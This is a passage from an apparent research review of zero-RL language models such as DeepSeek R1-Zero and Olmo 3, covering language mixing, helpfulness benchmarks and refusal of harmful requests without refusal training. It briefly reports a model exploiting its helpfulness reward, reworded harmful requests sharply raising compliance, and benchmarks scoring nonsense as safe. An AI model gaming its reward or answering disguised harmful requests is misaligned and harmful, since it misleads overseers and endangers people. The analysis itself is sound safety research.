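If mixing helps a model think, suppressing it should lower accuracy. Li and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B-Preview by blocking English words whenever the question was in Chinese, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points. They also trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help or hurt. Guiding the model's switches with it raised accuracy by up to 2.92 points. But on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, the model did better when confined to Chinese. Blocking words also interrupts the model just as it is about to switch, which could account for some of the 5.6-point loss.

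Wang, Lange and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of mixing languages comes from using a language the model handles well, and that alternating between languages adds nothing. They restricted which scripts three models could reason in. On Hindi puzzles, allowing only the Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to unrestricted reasoning. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters did no better than allowing only one of them. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, models did about as well in the question's own script as with no restriction. The models' internal activations fit this account. When one model read a Hindi puzzle, most of its layers favoured Latin-script words, and Hindi script appeared only in the last few.

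*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) reports that models do worse on reasoning tasks when their language switches are unpredictable and better when the switches are accurate, while fluency makes no significant difference. These are correlations, and a model whose reasoning is already failing may well switch more erratically.

Some mixing must come from pretraining, because Qwen2.5-32B switched languages on 15% of Chinese problems before any RL. A reward for correctness would do little to remove it if it didn't affect the answer. But even if mixing doesn't reduce accuracy, a user who reads only Chinese can't check a step written in English.

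Switching to English seems to improve a model's reasoning when the other language is one it handles poorly, such as Hindi or Swahili. There is less reason to think switching helps R1-Zero, whose base model was trained on a lot of both English and Chinese. The known examples of its mixing are mostly brief English passages in responses to Chinese questions. No experiment has tested whether these passages helped, and a habit left over from pretraining is enough to explain them.

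## Helpfulness on requests that have no checkable answer

Many requests to chat assistants have no correct answer to check against. One of DeepSeek's training examples for R1 asks for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". A program can check the ending, but no simple rule can check whether the poem is good. R1-Zero's training included no requests of this kind. If it handles them well, the ability must come from the base model or have carried over from its training on maths, code, science and logic.

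The best evidence comes from the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, which gives scores for R1-Zero, R1 and three intermediate models, so readers can see which kinds of training made the models more helpful.

### Three tests of helpfulness

IF-Eval contains requests with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a word to avoid. Under the strict scoring that DeepSeek used, a reply passes only if it follows every instruction in the request. For the poem, this kind of test would check only the ending.

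AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard can, in principle, score replies to requests that have no checkable answer, such as writing a poem. A judge model compares the tested model's reply with a fixed reference model's reply to the same request and picks the better one. The score is the tested model's win rate. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as its reference and ArenaHard uses an older GPT-4, so their scores aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek gave the judge only the text after each reasoning trace, so that long traces couldn't influence the result.

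### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek built R1 in four stages:

1. Cold-start fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on a few thousand of R1-Zero's answers to reasoning problems, rewritten in a conversational style, to make the model Dev1.
2. Reasoning RL. Dev1 went through RL with correctness rewards and the language consistency reward, and became Dev2.
3. Mixed fine-tuning. The team went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples to make Dev3. About 600,000 were reasoning responses, and the other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. Many of the latter came from the data DeepSeek had used to tune its ordinary assistant, DeepSeek-V3.
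4. Final RL. Dev3 had another 1,700 steps of RL and became R1. For the last 400 steps, DeepSeek added general requests and scored the replies with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The table shows the scores, with AIME 2024 for comparison.

| Model | Most recent training | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining | 58.6 | not given | not given | 15.6 |
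| R1-Zero | Zero RL | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 | 77.9 |
| Dev1 | Cold-start fine-tuning | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| Dev2 | Reasoning RL | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| Dev3 | Mixed fine-tuning | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Final RL | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary chat tuning | 86.1 | 70.0 | 85.5 | 39.2 |

Dev1 scored far higher than R1-Zero on all three helpfulness tests and 19 points lower on AIME. The two models were trained separately from the same base model, so the lower score doesn't mean that conversational training destroyed mathematical skill. DeepSeek attributes it to the small dataset, only a few thousand examples, from which Dev1 learned to reason. Later training stages closed the gap on AIME, but R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8 against 88.1) and on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (71.5 against 75.8).

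Comparing Dev1 with Dev2 is the most direct test of whether correctness rewards make a model more helpful, because they are the same model before and after reasoning RL. AIME rose by 15 points, AlpacaEval by 5.7 and IF-Eval by 0.3, while ArenaHard fell by 3.8. DeepSeek concludes that this kind of RL has limited influence on tests of user preference. However, Dev1 could already reply like an assistant, and a base model that often fails to answer at all has more to gain from RL.

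Mixed fine-tuning added about 6 points each on IF-Eval and AlpacaEval and about 2 on ArenaHard. The final stage then raised AlpacaEval by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7, although only its last 400 steps included general requests.

Some of that last jump may come from training R1 to score well with a judge much like the one in the tests. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies that DeepSeek-V3 had compared using ArenaHard's judging format. DeepSeek also found that a model could exploit this reward. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, so the team kept this part of training short. But R1 also did well with human users, tying for first place in January 2025 in a ranking that adjusts for style on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two anonymous models.

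### What R1-Zero could do without examples

R1-Zero scored 53.6 on ArenaHard, which means the judge preferred its replies to those of a chat-tuned GPT-4 slightly more than half the time. A model that continued each request with more requests would lose nearly every comparison. R1-Zero must therefore have answered many open requests usefully, with no examples of how to do so beyond those in its pretraining text. It is unclear how much RL contributed to this, because DeepSeek doesn't give preference scores for the base model.

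Nor did R1-Zero lack knowledge. It scored 30.3 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, against 30.1 for R1 and 24.9 for DeepSeek-V3.

Presentation could partly explain why R1-Zero scored lower. If it gave only a final answer to open requests, as it did to reasoning problems, the judge saw none of the useful material in its reasoning trace. The scores would then understate what R1-Zero had worked out, but they would still fairly measure what a user reading only the reply would get.

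A program scores IF-Eval, so presentation to a judge can't explain the result there. R1-Zero followed all the instructions in 46.6% of requests, 12 points fewer than its base model. DeepSeek may have prompted the two models differently, and earlier results show how much that can matter. If the comparison is fair, long training that rewarded correct answers made the model worse at following instructions, possibly because the training prompts always asked for a solution in the same fixed format and gave it no practice with requests about length, wording or layout.

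R1-Zero's programming results were similarly split. It beat DeepSeek-V3 on the contest-style problems of LiveCodeBench, 50.0 to 36.2. But on Aider-Polyglot, where a model must edit code and write its changes in a set format, it scored 12.2 to DeepSeek-V3's 49.6. Trouble with the format can't be the whole explanation, because Dev1 followed instructions much better than R1-Zero and scored only 6.7.

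### How much of the gap is style

Judge models tend to prefer long replies, which can change how models rank. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists AlpacaEval scores with and without a correction for length. The correction lowers the win rate of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 71.7% to 53.9% and raises that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 45.5% to 55.4%, putting GPT-4o ahead. DeepSeek reports the corrected version of AlpacaEval, so length alone shouldn't account for the difference between R1-Zero and R1, though tone and layout still could.

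Ettinger and colleagues found the same bias while building Olmo 3 Instruct. Preference data often pairs a long preferred reply with a short rejected one, and models trained on it become wordy. When the team limited the length difference in chat data to 100 tokens, the model's maths scores fell, but the researchers who tried the model almost always preferred the shorter replies.

AlpacaEval and IFEval measure different things. Preference training raised one 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's AlpacaEval score from 23.8 to 49.8, while its IFEval score stayed at 83. Before preference training, the model's AlpacaEval score was close to R1-Zero's, even though it had been trained on a large set of instruction data and followed most instructions. A model can therefore score in the twenties on AlpacaEval and still be a working, if unpolished, assistant. R1-Zero scored only 46.6 on IFEval, which suggests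 that it also had trouble following instructions.

Another comparison by Ettinger and colleagues is consistent with the results of DeepSeek's reasoning-RL stage. They fine-tuned one version of the Instruct model on reasoning traces and then on ordinary instruction data, and another version only on the instruction data. The version trained on reasoning traces scored higher on a maths test (65.9 against 60.3) but almost the same on AlpacaEval (27.1 against 27.0). In a smaller test on OLMo 2, adding real user conversations to the fine-tuning mix raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2, while adding maths examples instead lowered it to 5.4 and cut IFEval from 61.7 to 54.0. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about RL.

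### Smaller models trained only on maths

Zero RL on small models gives a more favourable result. Zeng and colleagues tested their ten base models before and after RL on maths, using IFEval and also MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 13.5 | 21.8 | 28.0 | 34.6 |
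| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 25.1 | 28.7 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.5 | 16.3 | 22.7 | 45.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 17.4 | 23.5 | 31.7 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.6 | 14.4 | 24.9 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.2 | 20.3 | 35.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.3 | 25.9 | 38.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.1 | 17.0 | 38.0 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.9 | 29.4 | 63.5 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.6 | 31.2 | 62.7 | 82.5 |

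IFEval scores rose for every model, by 5.9 points on average, and Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that the training generalises. The MMLU scores suggest that it generalised by improving how the models present their answers. Mistral-Small-24B went from 31.7 to 78.8, and maths problems can't have taught it that much law, history and medicine. It must have already known most of the answers but failed to give them in a form the test could score.

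Much of the IFEval gain could have the same cause. Base models often keep writing past the answer, which would break any length limit. A model that learns from maths to stop after answering will pass more of these checks without getting better at following instructions. Mistral-7B gained 8.3 points even though its long maths responses had turned into mixed-language gibberish.

If this is right, a base model that already follows many instructions should gain little. DeepSeek-V3-Base fits that pattern. It started at 58.6, far above all ten of these models, and R1-Zero scored lower. But this is only one case, and its training differed from theirs in many other ways.

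The gains are also small compared with how much IFEval scores fall when the prompts change. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models on IFEval++, a harder version built from rephrased and altered prompts. The best open model dropped from 92.1 to 71.0, and another from 58.0 to 22.2. The best of the ten maths-trained models started from only 31.2 on the original test.

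### Narrow training and general instruction following

A year before most of this work, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues at Stanford found in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) that training on one narrow task could make a base model follow instructions in general. They used supervised fine-tuning on two base models, Llama-2-7B and an early OLMo, and compared each result with a version of the same base model trained on 1,030 varied instruction examples. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval's requests, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. These figures aren't comparable with DeepSeek's because the instruction-trained opponent is much weaker than GPT-4 Turbo.

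| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Requests for short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Varied responses, without the requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |

Maths word problems worked best of the single tasks. When asked how US states got their names, the maths-trained Llama wrote a few paragraphs about the question, with some errors, and didn't turn it into a calculation. The main trace of its training was that it tended to end replies with four hash marks and a number, as the maths solutions did.

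The bottom row of the table is stranger, because that training never showed the model a request. Hewitt and colleagues explain it by showing that base models can already match requests with suitable responses. Given an instruction, its proper response, and a response written for some other instruction, they checked how often

$$p(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p(\text{other response} \mid \text{instruction})$$

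The Llama base model gave the response that matched a request a higher probability than a response to a different request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. The base model still fails to answer because some other continuation is much more likely than either response. Suppose that after a request for a recipe, a recipe has a probability of one in a million, a biography one in 100 million, and another request one in ten. Training that made all assistant-like responses a million times likelier would give them relative weights of 1, 0.01 and 0.1. The model would then usually write the recipe, even though the training didn't teach it that recipes follow requests for recipes.

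The change needed can be very simple. Hewitt and colleagues left Llama's weights alone and multiplied its next-word probabilities by those of a small hand-written model:

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)$$

Here $w$ is the next word and $x$ is the text so far. The hand-written model had three rules, which made stopping more likely as the response grew, discouraged words that had already appeared, and changed the probabilities of 15 words. The last rule made words such as "I" and "We" less likely, because the base model often began mistaken refusals with them. Together the rules raised the win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%, about the same as fine-tuning on maths. Removing the stopping rule lowered the win rate most, to 10.4%.

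These results make it plausible that zero RL on maths could accidentally produce a general assistant. A correctness reward favours responses that address the question, and it can teach a model to end its response. The effect doesn't seem to depend on instruction data in the pretraining text, since OLMo's developers had not deliberately included any. But the maths examples in this experiment were themselves a narrow kind of instruction data. People had written each solution as a complete reply to a question, and the model learned to imitate the whole reply, whereas RL gives a model no such text to imitate.

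How well a zero-RL model handles open requests may also depend partly on which opening words it learned from maths, though nobody seems to have tested this. The chess-trained models answered almost every request with a chess game, and the researchers speculate that this may be because nearly all games begin with one of a few moves. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that RL mainly changes the first two tokens, so the opening may matter in zero RL too. "Okay" can begin a letter or a proof, but "To determine" is an awkward way to start a poem.

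DeepSeek's cold-start stage looks like the same effect in a much larger model. After training on example answers to reasoning problems, Dev1 scored 50.1 on AlpacaEval, twice R1-Zero's score. The examples can't have taught it much about writing letters or giving advice, but each was a complete reply with a worked solution addressed to the reader, which R1-Zero's reward had never required. However, DeepSeek-V3 had helped to rewrite the examples, so Dev1 may also have picked up some of the style of a chat-tuned model.

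## Refusing harmful requests without refusal training

A model that has learned to answer whatever people ask may also answer requests it should refuse. DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero had no term for harm, and a refusal could not earn the accuracy reward because every training question had a correct answer. If RL mostly leaves behaviors it doesn't reward unchanged, a zero-RL model should refuse harmful requests about as often as its base model.

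### Refusals before any chat tuning

In 2024 many researchers assumed that base models never refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues wrote in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that base models "do not refuse harmful requests". They didn't count refusals, but inferred this from the fact that base models don't follow instructions in general.

Arditi and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal in chat models. They gave harmful and harmless instructions to four chat models and the base models behind them. In both groups, the pattern was strong for the harmful instructions and weak for the harmless ones. They concluded that chat tuning uses a distinction already present in the base models.

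Later that year, other researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, formatting each request as a user's message for an assistant to answer. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat-tuned versions refused 90%.

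The layout probably explains why this result differs from the earlier assumption. When the text shows someone making a harmful request to an assistant, a refusal is a likely next line. Pythia-12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant", and all of them when the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant.

The models may have learned some of their refusals from chatbot text in the pretraining data, since Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 both came out after ChatGPT. Google also filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce unsafe content. Alibaba mixed instruction data and model-written text into Qwen2's pretraining, and may have done so for Qwen 1.5 too. Neither model's refusals can therefore reliably show what ordinary web text teaches.

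LLaMA 1 is a better test, because its developers collected its web pages before ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half of the requests. Its chat-tuned version, Vicuna, explained at length why a request was wrong, while the base model gave short, blunt refusals and often said that it didn't understand or didn't know how to help. The researchers called these "incompetent refusals". People write "Sorry, I can't help with that" all over the web for reasons unrelated to harm, and LLaMA 1 may have picked up the phrase there. RL looks likely to weaken these refusals, since "I don't know how" never earns a reward for correctness.

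Olmo 3 is now more useful to study than any of these models because anyone can search its training data. Wang, Dravid and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from its pretraining and mid-training sources in which a paragraph opens with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". In their tests, the 7-billion-parameter base model, which had no chat tuning, refused 56% of unsafe requests but only 5.5% of safe requests with similar wording.

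### Unsafe rates across the Olmo 3 family

The best evidence on how zero RL affects this behaviour comes from Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They tested twelve 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models: the base model, the five RL-Zero models, and three successive stages each of the chat-tuned Instruct and Think models.

Each model answered 436 requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harmful request, and 1,200 from AILuminate, a test from the industry group MLCommons. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer gave substantive help with the harmful request, and the unsafe rate is the share of answers that did. The last column of the table gives results from SORRY-Bench's own judge, a small model that scores whether a response fulfils the request.

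| Olmo 3 7B model | SORRY-Bench unsafe rate | AILuminate unsafe rate | SORRY-Bench requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| RL-Zero, general chat | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |
| RL-Zero, maths | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| RL-Zero, mix of all four | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
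| Instruct, after SFT only | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, after SFT only | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |

Chat tuning greatly reduced unsafe responses, and nearly all of the reduction came from supervised fine-tuning. This stage cut the SORRY-Bench unsafe rate from 39.0% to 3.0% for Instruct and to 8.9% for Think. Preference training then raised the rates to 5.3% and 12.2%, and the final RL stage lowered them to 3.9% and 7.6%.

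The maths model is the most similar to R1-Zero in this group, and its unsafe rate changed little. The rate was 3.9 points below the base model's on one test and 3.8 points above it on the other. Chance could easily explain the first difference, and perhaps the second. These results are consistent with a correctness reward for maths having no effect on refusal.

The other four RL-Zero models differed more from the base model. Their SORRY-Bench rates range from 10.3% to 55.7%, although all started from the same weights and none was fine-tuned on refusal examples after mid-training.

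Random variation in the responses can't explain a spread that wide. Latif and colleagues took only one response per request, always choosing the most probable next token, which still isn't perfectly repeatable. But when they ran the fine-tuned Instruct model a second time, its rates changed by less than one percentage point, from 3.0% to 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and from 4.8% to 5.4% on AILuminate.

The choice of judge matters more. In a separate comparison with a different procedure, three judge models gave the following unsafe rates.

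| Olmo 3 7B model | Claude Haiku | GPT | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 33% | 28% |
| RL-Zero, general chat | 67% | 31% | 21% |
| RL-Zero, maths | 46% | 41% | 20% |

Haiku rated the general-chat model the least safe of the three, GPT the maths model, and Opus the base model. When the judges disagreed about a response, Haiku was often the only one to call it unsafe. Many of those responses were borderline explanations, long discussions of a harmful topic, or short, ambiguous answers. A model trained for conversation probably writes more borderline explanations and long discussions. Opus sometimes declined to score requests on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, and Latif and colleagues left those out, so Opus's figures may cover a milder set of requests.

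It is therefore uncertain whether general-chat training made Olmo more dangerous than its base model. The evidence for a gap between the chat-tuned models and the base model is stronger. That gap is far larger than the differences among the three models in the second table, and Latif and colleagues report that the judges ranked the study's models in nearly the same order overall, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98.

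### Why the RL-Zero models differ so much

The general-chat model fulfilled 89% of the harmful requests, according to SORRY-Bench's own judge. Its reward presumably depended on how well it replied to every message, which would do little to preserve a habit of declining.

The instruction-following model fulfilled fewer harmful requests than either final chat-tuned model, and its unsafe rate on AILuminate was slightly below that of Think. Its low rate is harder to interpret, because a model can have a low unsafe rate for reasons unrelated to refusing. The result may not mean that a reward for following checkable instructions, such as a length limit, produced a model about as safe as one trained on thousands of examples of good conduct.

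Missing answers can distort a model's measured safety, as Latif and colleagues show with VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. It gave a final answer to only 765 of the 1,200 AILuminate requests, and 140 of those answers were unsafe, which is 18.3% of answers but only 11.7% of requests. Most of the responses without a final answer were very long and repetitive. When the researchers sampled the model's words in the usual way on a smaller set of requests, it answered 97% of the time.

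The audit counted an empty response as a recorded answer and as safe, so a model that often returned nothing would appear to have both full coverage and a low unsafe rate. All twelve Olmo models have a recorded answer to every request, but there is no published count of how many of those answers were empty. Empty responses could therefore account for some of the answers counted as safe.

It might also have written useless answers. A program that checks length or forbidden words can pass a reply that says very little. The chess-trained models in the previous section answered almost every request with a chess game, so they would look very safe if judged by their unsafe rate. A code-trained model that responded to a request for hate speech with an unrelated program would also lower its unsafe rate. This could partly explain why the code model improved by 13 points on SORRY-Bench but by less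 than 3 on AILuminate.

A model can score as safe on a benchmark because it produces nonsense. When Latif and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of the fine-tuned Instruct model until its output became incoherent, SORRY-Bench's judge scored it as fulfilling 0% of the harmful requests. Haiku still classified 5.7% of those responses as unsafe, a higher share than at normal settings.

The remaining possibility is that the instruction-following model really does refuse. Its training requests probably looked more like messages to a chatbot than maths problems do, so RL may have strengthened the assistant character the base model picked up from its training text, including its refusals. The mixed model, which was trained on all four subjects, has a SORRY-Bench rate of 20.2%, compared with an average of 31.7% for the four single-subject models. This is some indirect evidence that instruction-following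 training has a strong effect, whether or not that effect is real refusal.

Counting refusals and testing the same models on harmless requests would show which explanation is right. An unsafe rate can't show this, because refusals, harmless answers and nonsense all count as safe. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often models refuse harmless requests.

The testing conditions also differed between models. The base model received each request as raw text to continue, while the RL-Zero models received it in their chat templates. Templates strongly affected accuracy in earlier experiments, so some of the change from base to RL-Zero could come from the prompt format. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens for RL-Zero, 1,024 for Instruct and 12,000 for Think. The judge read only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of a long response, so it could have missed harmful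 material in the middle. This would be most likely with the maths model, if it writes long reasoning here too.

Both sets of requests were public before Olmo 3 came out, so they may have been in the models' training data. Rewording a request can also make a model more likely to fulfill it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a chat-tuned model, fulfilled 13.1% of the original SORRY-Bench requests but 91.5% of the same requests when they were rewritten in the most effective of 20 styles. The rewording test included no Olmo models, so it is unknown whether the instruction-following model's 10.3% would change if the requests were reworded.

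### A maths opening that made refusals more selective

Wang and colleagues measured refusal and harm separately, which shows differences that the unsafe rate alone does not. They used XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound similar. One safe request, for example, asks how to "kill" a Python process, that is, stop a running program. The Olmo-3-7B base model answered each request eight times in a plain user-and-assistant layout. The WildGuard classifier then labelled whether each response was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

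In some runs, the researchers supplied the start of the response. One opening was the blank line and "Okay" that had greatly raised the model's maths scores. Another was an apology.

| Opening supplied | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful responses to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| Maths opening | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Apology | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |

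The maths opening, which the researchers had chosen only for its effect on maths, almost eliminated harmful responses, and the model refused slightly fewer harmless requests than before. The apology prevented harmful responses just as well, but with it the model refused nine in ten harmless requests, which would make it useless as an assistant.

Some responses were harmless even though they did not refuse the request. With no opening supplied, 43.7% of responses to unsafe requests were not refusals, and WildGuard classified only 62% of those as harmful. With the maths opening, 18.1% were not refusals, and about 1% of those were harmful. Fewer than 6% of responses to unsafe requests reached the length limit, so most of the harmless non-refusals were complete responses. A model could apparently discuss a dangerous request without helping with it.

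The opening seems to make the model consider a request before responding, when it might otherwise have answered immediately. For example, when asked how to commit a massacre, the model restated what the user wanted, called it "a serious and illegal question", and refused in all eight attempts. When asked how to kill a Python process, it also restated the request, then planned an explanation and gave it.

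This habit probably comes from the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data, which mostly begin with "Okay". Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activations at the end of the maths opening with those produced by training documents, and the closest matches were all reasoning traces. Many of the traces came from models that already had chat tuning, such as Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini. If those traces included checks on whether a request was acceptable, Olmo could have learned to make similar checks by predicting the text, and the base model's refusals would then come indirectly from the other models' chat tuning.

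Reasoning does not always strengthen refusal. Some other openings weakened refusal in Olmo, and on two Qwen3 base models the openings that helped with maths also weakened it. Latif and colleagues tested the chat-tuned Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Switching the trace on raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four sizes, from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the largest, where the change could be due to chance. Whether reasoning makes a model more careful may depend on the reasoning it learned from.

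### Why maths training didn't pass on the benefit

The RL-Zero maths model was about as unsafe as its base, which is puzzling because RL on maths makes the "Okay" opening much more common, and that opening nearly eliminates harmful responses in the base model.

A rough calculation shows how large the benefit could have been. In Wang and colleagues' own RL run on Olmo-3-7B, the probability of the opening on maths problems rose to 0.65. Suppose the trained model also began 65% of its responses to unsafe requests this way, and that the harm rates in the table still applied. The share of harmful responses would be

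$$0.65 \times 0.2\% + 0.35 \times 27.3\% \approx 9.7\%$$

which is about a third of the original 27.3%. Nothing like that happened on SORRY-Bench or AILuminate.

The simplest explanation is that the model doesn't open with "Okay" when a request isn't about maths. "Okay" was not among the base model's 20 most likely openings for responses to unsafe requests, so the researchers had to add it to the test by hand. RL would have had to make it common in responses to a type of request that never appeared in training. Even rewording a maths prompt stopped Olmo-3-32B from starting well, and a request for help with a crime is much further from the training data.

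The two sets of requests also differ. XSTest's unsafe requests include blatant ones, like the question about a massacre, while SORRY-Bench also has milder ones, such as a request for words to irritate an unemployed spouse. A model that reasons before answering might identify a blatant request as illegal and still help with a milder one. RL may also have changed how the maths model continues after the opening "Okay", so that it now solves whatever follows.

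These explanations lead to different predictions. If the maths model rarely begins its SORRY-Bench responses with "Okay", adding that opening should lower its unsafe rate. If it already begins that way and still helps with harmful requests, the opening no longer affects whether it refuses. Nobody seems to have published either test.

### The argument that correctness rewards leave safety alone

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, offer a mathematical reason to expect little change. They treat a model as choosing among several ways of responding to a request $x$. Way $r$ has a probability $s(r)$ of being safe and a probability $g(r)$ of earning the reward. RL with a penalty for drifting from the starting model multiplies the probability of each way by a weight $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales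 so that the probabilities sum to one. It follows that

$$\text{change in safe rate} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

with the covariance and the average taken over the starting model's responses. If the rewarded ways of responding are neither safer nor less safe than the others, the covariance is zero and so is the change. A harmful request outside the training tasks earns no reward however the model responds. Every way then has the same weight, and the safe rate stays where it was.

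This treats each request separately, but in a real network the same weights produce the response to a maths problem and the response to a dangerous request, so training on one can alter the other. The spread among the Olmo RL-Zero models suggests that this happens.

Cho and colleagues also derive a limit for cases where the covariance isn't zero. The safe rate can't change by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ measures how far the trained model's choices have moved from the starting model's. This limit can be too loose to be useful. When RL raised the probability of Olmo-3-7B's favoured opening from 0.14 to 0.65, the shift in openings alone gave

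$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65^2}{0.14} + \frac{0.35^2}{0.86} - 1} \approx 1.47$$

If the same shift occurred on harmful requests, the formula's upper bound on the change in the safe rate would be 147 percentage points, which is uninformative because a rate cannot change by more than 100 points.

Their experiments agree better with the Olmo maths result. They compared six models trained by RL on maths or code with the models they started from, using 1,418 harmful requests in five sets, from hate speech to physical danger. On average, RL hardly changed how harmful the responses were. Three of the six were zero-RL models, including two from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, and the other three began as chat-tuned assistants. Changes in opposite directions would cancel out in the average, so it can't show that the zero-RL models stayed the same. All six also came from the Qwen2.5 family, whose base models already behave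 much like assistants.

Cho and colleagues describe the outcome as maintaining safety guardrails, which is good news for a chat-tuned model because it already has guardrails. For a zero-RL model, the same finding would mean only that it is about as unsafe as its base model. Olmo's base model gave real help with more than a third of the harmful requests.

### What is known about R1-Zero

Nobody seems to have published a safety evaluation of R1-Zero. The safety report in the *DeepSeek-R1* paper covers R1 instead. DeepSeek rates R1's own safety as moderate, similar to that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and says a separate risk control system improves it.

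*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports less favourable results from an outside test. R1 gave harmful responses to 58.8% of the misinformation requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and to a substantial number of those about cybercrime and about chemical and biological weapons. The test did not include R1-Zero, and R1's results are a poor guide to how R1-Zero would respond because they reflect chat tuning that it never had.

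The evidence on whether R1-Zero would refuse harmful requests is mixed. The OpenAI answers in DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining text probably included some refusals, and the prompt template names an assistant, which made other base models more likely to refuse. But the template's Assistant solves what the user asks, and refusing never earned R1-Zero the accuracy reward. Results from the Olmo maths model suggest that a model trained on maths gives unsafe responses about as often as its base model. That may not hold for R1-Zero, whose training covered more subjects, and nobody seems to have measured the rate for DeepSeek-V3-Base either.

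The lack of a measurement of how R1-Zero responds to harmful requests matters more because the model is capable. A model that can't solve hard problems may do little damage even when it tries to help with a dangerous request. DeepSeek warns that R1's stronger reasoning makes dangerous plans more workable when someone gets past its safeguards. The same concern may apply to R1-Zero, which scored higher than R1 on graduate-level science questions.

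## Rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness directly, without demonstrations

R1-Zero was trained without example responses and without a reward for helpful replies or for refusing harmful requests, so we can't tell from its faults which of the two it needed. Later experiments add the reward but still leave out the examples. If a base model trained this way becomes helpful or careful, demonstrations aren't the only way to teach that behavior.

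### Teaching refusal with labels and a phrase list

In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach refusal without demonstrations. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a safety reward that a few lines of code can calculate, and called the result AlphaAlign-Zero.

Each request went into a template with instructions to assess its safety inside one pair of tags and then answer inside another. The template also supplied the wording of a refusal, "Sorry, I can't comply", for unsafe requests. The reward was

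$$R = \begin{cases} r_f V_f + r_a V_r & \text{if the request is harmful} \\ r_f V_f - r_a V_r & \text{if it is harmless} \end{cases}$$

where $V_f$ is 1 if the response uses the tags properly and $V_r$ is 1 if the answer contains one of about 20 stock refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The weights $r_f$ and $r_a$ are fixed.

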